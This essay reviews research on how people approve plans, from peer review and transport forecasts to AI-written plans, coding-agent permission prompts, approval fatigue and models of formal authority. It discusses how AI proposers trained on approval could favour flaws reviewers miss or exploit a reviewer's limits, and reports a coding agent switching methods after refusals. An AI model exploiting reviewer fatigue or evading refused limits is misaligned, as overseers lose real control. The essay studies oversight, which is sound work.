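*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews, although the trials gave inconsistent results and had a high risk of bias because participants dropped out. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Longer training may help more. Schroter and colleagues cite observational research that linked extended training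 in statistics and epidemiology with better reviews, but people who chose such training may have been better reviewers anyway.

### Easy to check, but easy to miss

Reviewers also miss errors that take no special knowledge to spot. In another experiment, 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95 per cent of its 39 discrepancies, according to the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*. Some of these were arithmetic mistakes. One measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table gave −29.3. Another table gave 18.1 per cent for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient accounts for half a per cent.

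Anyone with a calculator could confirm either mistake in seconds, but only if they thought to check that number. A long plan may contain hundreds of figures, so a minister could miss a mistake even in the parts that are easy to verify. Software could do much of this checking, at least for numbers that have to agree with one another.

People generally spot a wrong calculation more easily than a missing detail, and software that checks a plan's figures against each other won't detect a missing figure.

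Reviewers also seem to be less critical when results are positive. In one experiment, reviewers received one of two versions of a fabricated paper, with identical methods sections but different results. Those who read the version with a positive result found fewer errors and scored the methods higher than those who read the version that reported no effect. Reviewers may likewise be less critical of a plan predicted to cut the waiting list by a quarter than of one with a small predicted benefit, even if both rest on the same assumptions about doctors.

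### Research ideas before and after the experiment

A plan can be free of errors and still fail when somebody carries it out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether experts can tell in advance which research proposals will work. The proposals came from an earlier study, in which expert reviewers had rated ideas from researchers and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas were about better ways to prompt language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors, and each was meant to take no more than three months.

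The team then recruited 43 researchers and gave each of them an idea at random from the topics they had chosen, without revealing whether a person or the AI system had written it. There were 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Finally, 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers from 1 to 10:

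| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers thought the AI ideas were better on every measure before the experiments, but the AI ideas scored lower on all of them afterwards. On the scale for finished papers, an effectiveness score of 6 means a method noticeably beats existing ones in some settings, and 3 means it is mostly no better.

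The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse is weaker. Their final scores were significantly lower on every measure except novelty if each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. None of the differences is significant when each project counts once. People also spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (94 on average, compared with 113), though reviewers thought both groups had followed the original proposals about equally well and written code of equal quality.

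Apart from the overall score, the average ratings of human ideas hardly changed after the experiment, but reviewers can be right about the average without knowing which ideas will succeed. The correlation between an idea's predicted effectiveness and its score after the experiment was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.17 means that the higher-rated of two ideas turns out better about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

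These correlations are imprecise because there were so few projects. For the AI ideas, the true figure could plausibly be from about −0.25 to 0.54. At the top of that range, the higher-rated of two ideas would get the better final score about 68 per cent of the time. Disagreement among the final reviewers also weakens the correlation, because their scores are an imperfect measure of how well the ideas worked. The experiment therefore gives little reason to trust an expert ranking of proposals that all look reasonable, though it doesn't prove that expert predictions are worthless.

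Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. When judging a proposal, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted that this was "pretty hard to predict". After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered the results. They also noticed weaknesses that many of the proposals had from the start, such as heavy computing requirements or no comparison with strong existing methods.

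Some AI proposals also promised work that proved impractical. One relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Another recommended recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to judge a model's answers in different languages, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the paper for lacking human evaluation. In all, researchers replaced the human evaluation in six AI ideas and no human ideas. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result, so impractical promises explain only a small part of the fall.

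A minister could easily make the same mistakes. If the referral plan promises that a specialist will answer every family doctor within two days, she may approve it largely for that reason, without asking whether the hospitals have enough specialists. She might also assume that doctors will follow the new rules, and consider only whether she likes the result.

Much stronger AI systems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet have appeared since, and their ideas may hold up better. That would improve the average plan a minister receives, but not necessarily her ability to pick out the bad ones. The ideas tested also came from a single field, where a method can fail for reasons that nobody understands even afterwards. Experts may predict better in fields with more settled knowledge, such as bridge design.

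### Why it is hard to compare plans

Experts' poor predictions may reflect a lack of evidence as much as poor judgement. In *A guide to megastudies*, Duckworth and Milkman (2022) argue that researchers know surprisingly little about which ways of changing behaviour work best in a given setting, because a typical study tests only one idea. An expert asked to choose among five ways of reducing referrals may have to compare five studies that involved different patients and measured success differently.

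A megastudy avoids this by testing many ideas at once on similar people, using the same measure of success. In one megastudy, researchers randomly assigned 61,293 members of a gym chain to one of more than 50 programmes to encourage exercise. Thirty scientists from 15 American universities had designed the programmes in small teams, according to *Megastudies*. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* reports that one programme, which offered a small reward for coming back after a missed workout, raised weekly visits by up to 27 per cent.

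A health service could compare several referral forms in the same way by randomly assigning them to practices, but it would need a better measure of success than the number of names on the list.

### What railways were supposed to cost

In the journal experiments, the errors were there to test the reviewers, and nobody gained if a paper got through. People who propose a railway usually want it built. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion in 20 countries. They took the forecast available when the authorities decided to build, or the closest one they could find, and they removed the effect of inflation:

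| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All projects | 28% | 39 |

Costs exceeded the forecast in 86 per cent of projects. The forecasts showed no sign of improving over 70 years, although methods and data had supposedly become much better.

An overrun doesn't by itself mean that the approval was a mistake. If a railway's benefits are worth twice its forecast cost, then after a typical overrun of 45 per cent they are still worth 1.4 times the actual cost, and a well-informed government would have built it anyway. If the benefits are worth only 1.3 times the forecast cost, the same overrun leaves them at 0.9 times the actual cost, and the railway wasn't worth building. Underestimated costs can also lead a government to choose the wrong one of two projects competing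 for the same money.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that the best explanation for the low forecasts is "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". If forecasters were honest and the task was just difficult, they argue, about as many forecasts would be too high as too low, and forecasters would learn from their mistakes over the decades. But promoters have strong reasons to give a low figure and rarely suffer for it, so they may have learned that underestimating benefits them.

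They describe ways to make a project look cheap without inventing a number. Promoters can leave out safety or environmental work that they will have to add later, or present the best possible outcome as the expected one. The company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors in its 1987 share sale that the techniques were well proven and that 10 per cent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost about twice the forecast. An investor who confirmed that the techniques were well proven could still have had no idea of the risk.

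The most direct evidence of lying comes from interviews by the planning researcher Martin Wachs, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues discuss. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts for American public transport projects to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the estimated cost and raised the expected number of passengers to please a local elected official who wanted the project to start. The official wanted the false numbers, so he wasn't deceived by them, though he may have helped to deceive other people who had to approve the spending. Requiring approval can't do much if the person who gives it is on the proposer's side.

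Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they haven't conclusively proved that lying is the main cause, and that proving it would require interviews about a large number of projects.

### Other explanations for the overruns

Promoters object that a forecast made at the time of the decision is bound to be rough, and that projects change afterwards. The Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, gained safer crossings, better pavements and new fences, so its final cost was for a different and safer railway. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the forecast at the time of the decision is the one that matters, because the decision was based on it. They add that nobody can predict which problem a particular tunnel will have, but experience shows that it will probably have one, so an honest forecast would include an allowance for it. This reply is strong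 for foreseeable changes but weaker if the authorities later chose to buy something better.

Several transport researchers, and the World Bank, have suggested another explanation, which is that promoters sincerely expect their projects to go well. This is more plausible than Flyvbjerg and colleagues allow. They don't believe that a whole profession could deceive itself for 70 years without learning, but learning requires feedback, and a large railway may take ten years to finish. By then the forecaster may have changed jobs, and everyone involved can blame the overrun on something peculiar to that project. Optimism doesn't explain the planners who admitted changing their figures, however.

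Selection could also produce overruns without any lying or optimism. Suppose three projects with the same true cost compete for the same money. Each has an honest forecast that is as likely to be too high as too low, and the government builds the project with the lowest forecast. That forecast is too low unless all three are too high, so the chance of an overrun is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. This is close to the 86 per cent in the data, but the match depends on the choice of three projects. Real projects also differ in their true costs, which would weaken the effect. Forecasters can't easily learn to correct this, because their forecasts are already right on average, and the overestimates that would balance the record are for projects that nobody built.

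Flyvbjerg and colleagues offer a possible reason why roads have smaller overruns than railways. Most American highway money goes to the states by formula, so a road's promoters have less need to make it look cheap to beat a rival. Selection would produce the same pattern, since less competition means less opportunity to pick the projects with the most flattering errors. The cost data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Both probably contribute, since Wachs's interviews show that at least some people falsified their forecasts.

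Which explanation is right may not matter much to someone designing an approval gate, because in each case the approved proposals are, on average, worse than they look. Approvers could have allowed for this by adding the typical overrun on similar projects to each new forecast. But overruns stayed at about the same level for decades, so either few approvers did this or promoters adapted to it.

### When the author is an AI system

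These experts did best with familiar kinds of flaw and with documents that were bad in many ways. They were much worse at finding what a document left out and at judging which of several reasonable proposals would succeed. The *BMJ* researchers, like an indifferent proposer, didn't select errors that reviewers tend to miss. Training on approval does select for such errors, so a plan from a system trained this way may contain few of the familiar flaws.

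The average detection rate would then be a poor guide. If a minister appoints three reviewers who each have a 29 per cent chance of finding a flaw, and their chances are independent, at least one of them will find it 64 per cent of the time. But if training has left only flaws that each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding, that figure falls to 14 per cent.

Flyvbjerg's promoters are a closer match, because many of them knew what the people approving the money wanted to hear. But they were people of ordinary ability, and anyone who had studied a few earlier railways could have challenged their forecasts. None of these reviewers faced an author far more capable than they were. In the journal experiments, the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so someone understood each one. That may not be true of the flaws in a plan by a far more capable author.

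In other ways these experiments were unfair to reviewers. The *BMJ* reviewers were unpaid, typically spent about two hours on a paper, had to comment on topics outside their specialities, and couldn't question the authors. A minister can put a team of officials on a plan for three months, demand the data behind it and ask the proposer to explain anything that looks odd. The team would probably find more than three of nine flaws, although no experiment described here measured how many more.

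In Si's experiment, reviewers learned much more about the ideas once somebody had carried them out, but testing 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours of skilled work. An AI system can write another 43 in a few minutes, so a government that tests proposals properly can test only a small share of those it could receive. Someone still has to read the proposals to choose which ones to test.

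## What happens when people approve plans written by AI systems?

The medical reviewers and transport officials judged other people's work. Researchers have also begun to measure how people judge work by AI systems. Their main concern is overreliance, or accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Most of this research used code, commands or research papers, but one experiment used whole plans.

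### Six everyday errands

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 paid participants recruited online worked with an AI assistant on six errands, such as booking flights. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model far weaker than today's. It wrote a numbered plan for each errand and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose three errands for which the assistant's plan was good and three for which it was flawed.

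About half the participants could edit each plan first by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. The others had to use it as it stood. Within each half, about half could also check and correct each action as the assistant worked. Nobody could refuse a plan outright, so this wasn't quite an approval gate, but everyone had to say whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result. He and colleagues rated the plans from 1 to 5:

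| Errand | Quality of the AI's plan | Average quality in the two groups that could edit | Trusted the unedited plan | Correct results from the unedited plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | 3 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 87% | 98% |
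| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 81% | 6% |

The last two columns cover the 63 people who could change neither the plan nor the assistant's actions.

Trust hardly varied with the quality of the plan. On average, the two groups that couldn't edit trusted both flawed and good plans 87 per cent of the time, so their trust didn't indicate whether a plan was flawed.

Some of this trust was more reasonable than it looks. The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, but it still worked 78 per cent of the time. The plan for Japan was good, but it usually failed because the assistant picked the wrong itinerary. There was no similar reason to trust the currency plan, which never worked. It put two exchanges into one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, but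 only 10 and 13 per cent of the two groups that could edit the plan got the correct result.

Editing improved the currency plan slightly but made all three good plans worse. On the alarm errand, where the assistant then worked unsupervised, the share of correct results fell from 95 to 75 per cent. Checking individual actions helped more on one errand, the trip to Japan, where it raised correct results from 6 to 23 per cent. Averaged over all six errands, people who could both edit plans and check actions got 56 per cent right, compared with 54 per cent for those who could do neither, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A minister with only a veto can reject a good plan, but one who can rewrite plans can also spoil a good plan by removing a step that later steps depend on.

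The flaws were mostly missing technical steps or breaches of the assistant's own format, so an experienced user might have caught more of them. The participants also had little at stake, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. One reported having "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". But the participants had all the information they needed to spot the flaws, whereas a minister reading the referral plan would have to think of the patients missing from it herself.

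### Confident and wrong

Programmers can run an AI system's code as well as read it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks, with code written by an AI agent. The code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch in the last two. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

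Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, their average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.1 when they hadn't, so their confidence barely indicated whether they had missed it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each person's checking had gone:

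| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. People checked in a general way, for instance by asking the agent to look over its own code, much more often than they failed to check at all. In five cases, they misread evidence that was on the screen.

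A minister who asks the proposer whether it has considered the risks is making the same kind of general check. Asking what happens to a patient whose doctor gives up on the form would be a targeted check.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so this doesn't prove that spending longer on a task helps people find defects. Skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

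After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their programs had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They checked no more often than before, but they targeted their checks better. One participant who had failed a task that seemed fine suspected a trap and looked harder. People can evidently become better reviewers when they learn quickly that they have missed something. A minister might not learn for years, if ever, that they had missed something in the referral plan.

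An obvious failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after an obvious one than on those that came before.

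The 39 per cent figure depended heavily on the defect, so it isn't a general rate of detection. Participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects in one task and 75 per cent in another. They were also judging finished code rather than plans.

### Fifty prompts later

A person who has to approve hundreds of actions may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests make reviewers less careful until they approve by reflex, perhaps long before any failure reveals the problem.

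Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for permission to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The gap suggests that people give plans more thought, which is encouraging for the use of human approval as a safeguard. But the rejection rate doesn't measure how many flawed plans users catch, because they may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach, want more detail or have changed their minds. If 20 of every 100 plans were flawed, users who rejected 39 of the 100 might have caught all 20 flawed plans or none.

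The 3 per cent is equally hard to interpret, because most requests are probably for safe, routine actions that people ought to approve. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

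Suppose people approve 97 per cent of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones. If dangerous commands are rare, an approved command is only about a tenth less likely to be dangerous than an unreviewed one.

The testers' behaviour may exaggerate the problem. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they could reasonably have assumed that nothing terrible would happen. However, they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not what for, and this might have made them more careful. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like fatigue, but people who click without reading also get through more prompts, so they may have been more common among the testers who reached fifty prompts.

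Plans also take much longer to read than commands. A command is often a single line, and an expert may see the danger in it at once, whereas a plan's harm may lie in something it leaves out. Approval fatigue is less of a threat to a minister who receives one plan a month than to a programmer who receives a hundred prompts a day, but the threat would grow if the proposer divided its plan into 200 small measures for the minister to sign separately. The testers in the experiment also missed a danger that was in plain view, which is worrying because the harm in the referral plan is harder to see.

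Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would by default use an automated check in place of most permission prompts. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the sessions, and users had mostly chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

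In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

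### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence of approval fatigue in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 people working in software and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

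One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read none of the code and shipped it once it seemed to run. These accounts are self-reported, and people who volunteer for such a survey may have unusually strong views about permissions. The 70 per cent who said they paid close attention to permissions may also have overstated how careful they were.

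About three-quarters of them looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider powers over the computer, and 64 per cent looked harder at unexpected requests. That is a sensible way to divide attention, but it works only if dangerous requests look unusual. A department's proposal for a longer referral form would look ordinary, so it wouldn't prompt that extra care.

Salerno and colleagues also describe another researcher's experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some participants wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow, and the others dealt with actions one at a time or left them to an automated reviewer. The written rules blocked fewer of the actions that went too far, and a person had explicitly approved most of those actions at the time.

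Refusing one action may not stop an AI system from pursuing the same goal in a way the reviewer would also reject. One interviewee refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and switched to another method. He couldn't tell whether the new method respected the limits he had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues want tools that let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Ministers who refuse a longer referral form likewise need to make clear whether they are rejecting only the form or any attempt to discourage referrals, or the next plan may discourage them by other means.

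### Does reviewing make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an idea that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are less able to take over when it fails. For example, if analysts in a health department spent five years reading an AI system's referral plans instead of writing their own, they would gradually lose the knowledge of doctors and patients that they need to spot a bad plan.

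They also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired reviewers tend to approve plans that are fluent, confident and easy to skim. Training on their approval then produces more plans like that, which encourage people to read even less closely. Such training would favour the flaws that reviewers miss and also cause reviewers to miss more of them. Salerno and colleagues make a related point about tools that learn a user's preferences, which is that a user who keeps clicking "allow" may only be tired.

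Mitchell and colleagues predict this loop in a position paper, without reporting a new experiment or presenting a measurement of the loop in any working system. Much of the evidence they cite for the loss of skill comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than from people who reviewed its plans. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment got better at finding silent defects over a session, while Anthropic's testers got worse. The programmers had seen the results of their mistakes, but the testers came to no harm when they approved a dangerous command. Feedback may therefore matter more than the amount of reviewing, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

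Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while the user of an agent must authorise actions in a long sequence as it unfolds. This is a good answer for real-time supervision but a weaker one for a written plan, which the reviewer can read at her own pace and put down when tired.

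Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records of what the agent did, would help, but argue that they are not enough, because users seldom read explanations closely and a wrong explanation can increase their trust. In Salerno's survey, 42 per cent of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's account of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or the amount of text.

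### Reviewers who had already answered the question

Some people reject an AI system's work with confidence and for good reasons. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers who had written two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The team gave each paper's research question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on the AI model, plus computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference.

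Both rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One paper was about detecting changes in the data fed to a certain kind of model. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". A proposer could make the same mistake by claiming that a plan has no bad consequences after looking at only six.

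Nguyen and the other reviewer, David Africa, had advantages that the people in the earlier experiments lacked. Their teams had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which approaches were promising and what a convincing answer would need, and they could compare the agent's results with their own. Kirgis and colleagues say that grading a paper this thoroughly takes days, while a conference reviewer may have only a few hours. The reviewers also did not need the agent's paper for their own work, whereas a programmer who rejects an agent's code still has a program to finish.

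The programmers who caught the missing refunds were probably helped most by having answered the question before they saw the agent's answer. They knew that a charge and an equal refund should leave nothing owing, so they could check the agent's answer against their own. The people who trusted a broken currency plan had nothing to compare it with.

These papers were fairly easy to reject, though. Both were over the page limit and very hard to read. The agents had asked AI systems to review their drafts, and one that they consulted repeatedly never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that Nguyen and Africa made later, although they mixed serious objections with trivial ones. A reviewer might have reached the same verdict in an afternoon. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misreported their results, so the reviewers weren't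 dealing with authors who tried to deceive them.

The study can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because it had only two papers and both were bad. A reviewer who rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own way of answering the question. A second agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, failed in similar ways, but this result is more informative about the agents than about the reviewers.

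A health department could copy the arrangement by having its analysts write their own plan for the waiting list before they opened the AI system's. If their plan cut the list to 88,000 and the system's cut it to 76,000 without treating anyone extra, they would want to know where the other 12,000 patients had gone. They could still miss the problem if they too thought of success as a shorter list. The department would also have to do much of the planning that it had hoped to hand over.

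## What do leaders gain or lose as reviewers?

Analysts in a health department may spend three months on a plan that their minister reads in an evening. She has the authority to approve it and answers for the results, but she usually receives only a short summary, late in the process, with few alternatives. Two economic models describe different weaknesses in her position. In one, the leader knows too little about the plan, while in the other she knows everything about it but has no control over which plan she is offered.

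### Signing what you don't understand

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). They point out that a country's president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate have several possible projects, which all look the same until somebody investigates. Some would do serious harm, so neither of them would pick one at random. If the boss learns enough, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite, and she can accept it or do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect to gain

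E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here B is the value she places on her favourite project, E is the chance that she becomes informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. The last term, α, is the share of B that she gets on average from his favourite project, so it measures how well their aims agree.

Suppose that B is 100, E is 0.2, e is 0.9 and α is 0.3. If the boss approves whatever the subordinate recommends when she is uninformed, her expected gain is 20 + 21.6, or 41.6. If she refuses everything she doesn't understand, it is only 20. Approving is better for her even though his favourite project is worth less than a third as much to her as her own. She still has formal authority, but he has real authority whenever he is informed and she is not.

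This defence of rubber-stamping depends on α being positive, as Aghion and Tirole assume, with employees in mind whose favourite projects are usually of some use to the firm. The plan that a misspecified optimiser ranks highest may be worse than doing nothing. If α were −0.3, signing unread plans would reduce the minister's expected gain to −1.6, while refusing them would still give her 20. So an uninformed minister needs to know at least whether the proposer's plans do more good than harm on average, and she can't learn that from the fall in the waiting list.

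Aghion and Tirole mention a partial remedy. A leader who knows that one of the possible projects would harm her can refuse to sign until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that he isn't recommending that one. Likewise, a minister who already knew of the danger could refuse any referral plan that didn't include a count of the sick people it would keep out of hospital.

The model also predicts that trust makes leaders check less. The boss investigates until the cost of a little more effort equals the benefit, (1 − αe) × B, which shrinks as the subordinate becomes more likely to recommend something good anyway. If the cost of her effort rises with the square of E, her chance of being informed, and e stays at 0.9, then raising α from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts E by about three-quarters. That is sensible if her trust is justified, but if a run of falling waiting lists has led her to overestimate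 α, she will cut back on checking when it is most needed.

A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, so she approves more projects that aren't the best for her. Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm should still accept some overload, because employees work harder on their ideas when the boss is too busy to overrule them. A minister who takes on more AI-written plans than she can study loses control without getting that benefit, because an AI system doesn't need that encouragement to work hard. This is true even if she doesn't suffer from approval fatigue.

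Urgency has a similar effect. When a plan is useful only for a short time, each week of investigation uses up more of its value, so the leader does better to sign sooner. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate whose aims differ from his boss's might delay his proposal for this reason. A boss who realised this would study late proposals more carefully.

### Take it or leave it

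More information would solve the minister's problem in Aghion and Tirole's model, but not the problem residents face in the model Romer and Rosenthal (1978) set out in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They studied local referendums in which officials propose a budget and residents can only accept it or keep a fallback set by law. Everyone knows exactly what is on offer, but the officials want to spend as much as possible, so they propose the largest budget that a majority will accept.

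The same reasoning applies to a single leader. Suppose the strictness of referral rules is measured on a scale where higher numbers are stricter. The minister's ideal is 0, the present rules are at −4, and the proposer's ideal is 10. If she cares only about the distance from her ideal, she will accept anything from −4 to 4, so the proposer offers 4. She understands the offer perfectly and accepts it, but she gains nothing, because the new rules are as much too strict for her as the old ones were too lax.

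The offer depends on how bad the present rules are:

| Present rules | Rules the minister would accept | Proposer's offer | Minister's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −4 | −4 to 4 | 4 | 0 |
| −8 | −8 to 8 | 8 | 0 |
| −12 | −12 to 12 | 10 | 2 |

The worse the status quo, the more the proposer can get. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one so expensive that they all would have preferred to spend less. By the same logic, a health minister is in a weak position to refuse a plan during a waiting-list crisis.

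The proposer has to know where the minister's limit is. An indifferent proposer would offer 10, which she would refuse, and the old rules would stay in place. A reviewer-modelling proposer would offer 4, which she would accept. Neither offer leaves her better off, but she would record the first as a refusal and the second as a successful reform. If she also lacks information, she can end up worse off. For example, if the proposer describes the new rules as a 4 when they are really a 7, she approves a plan that is 3 further from her ideal than the rules it replaces.

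Romer and Rosenthal prove results about a simplified vote but don't test them. They propose a test using school districts in Oregon, where the amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916. In many districts that amount was zero, so voters who rejected the school board's budget faced a very bad fallback. The model predicts higher spending there than in otherwise similar districts. The model also covers only one vote. A minister who deals with the same proposer every month can refuse a proposal of 4 today in the hope of being offered 2 next time. Most ministers can also ask for changes, which the voters in the model can't do.

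### "A fair chance"

President John F. Kennedy had both problems when he reviewed a plan to invade Cuba in 1961. His predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, had authorised it, and the CIA had developed it during 1960, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. CIA-trained Cuban exiles were to land on the coast and overthrow Fidel Castro's government.

Some members of the new administration doubted the plan from the beginning. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that at a meeting on 28 January, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, questioned whether so small a force could achieve anything worthwhile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were already having the plan evaluated and sent him the result on 3 February.

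Their evaluation, which appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, reached 17 conclusions. The Chiefs began by saying that success depended on how many Cubans supported the landing. About 1,000 exiles would face 32,000 soldiers and police and at least 200,000 militia. The Chiefs thought that the landing itself would probably work, but that without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually defeat the force. They called the exiles' supply arrangements "marginal at best". They warned that their view of the exiles' fighting ability was based on second- and third-hand reports, and recommended sending a team of officers to assess it. Their last conclusion was that, despite these shortcomings, the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

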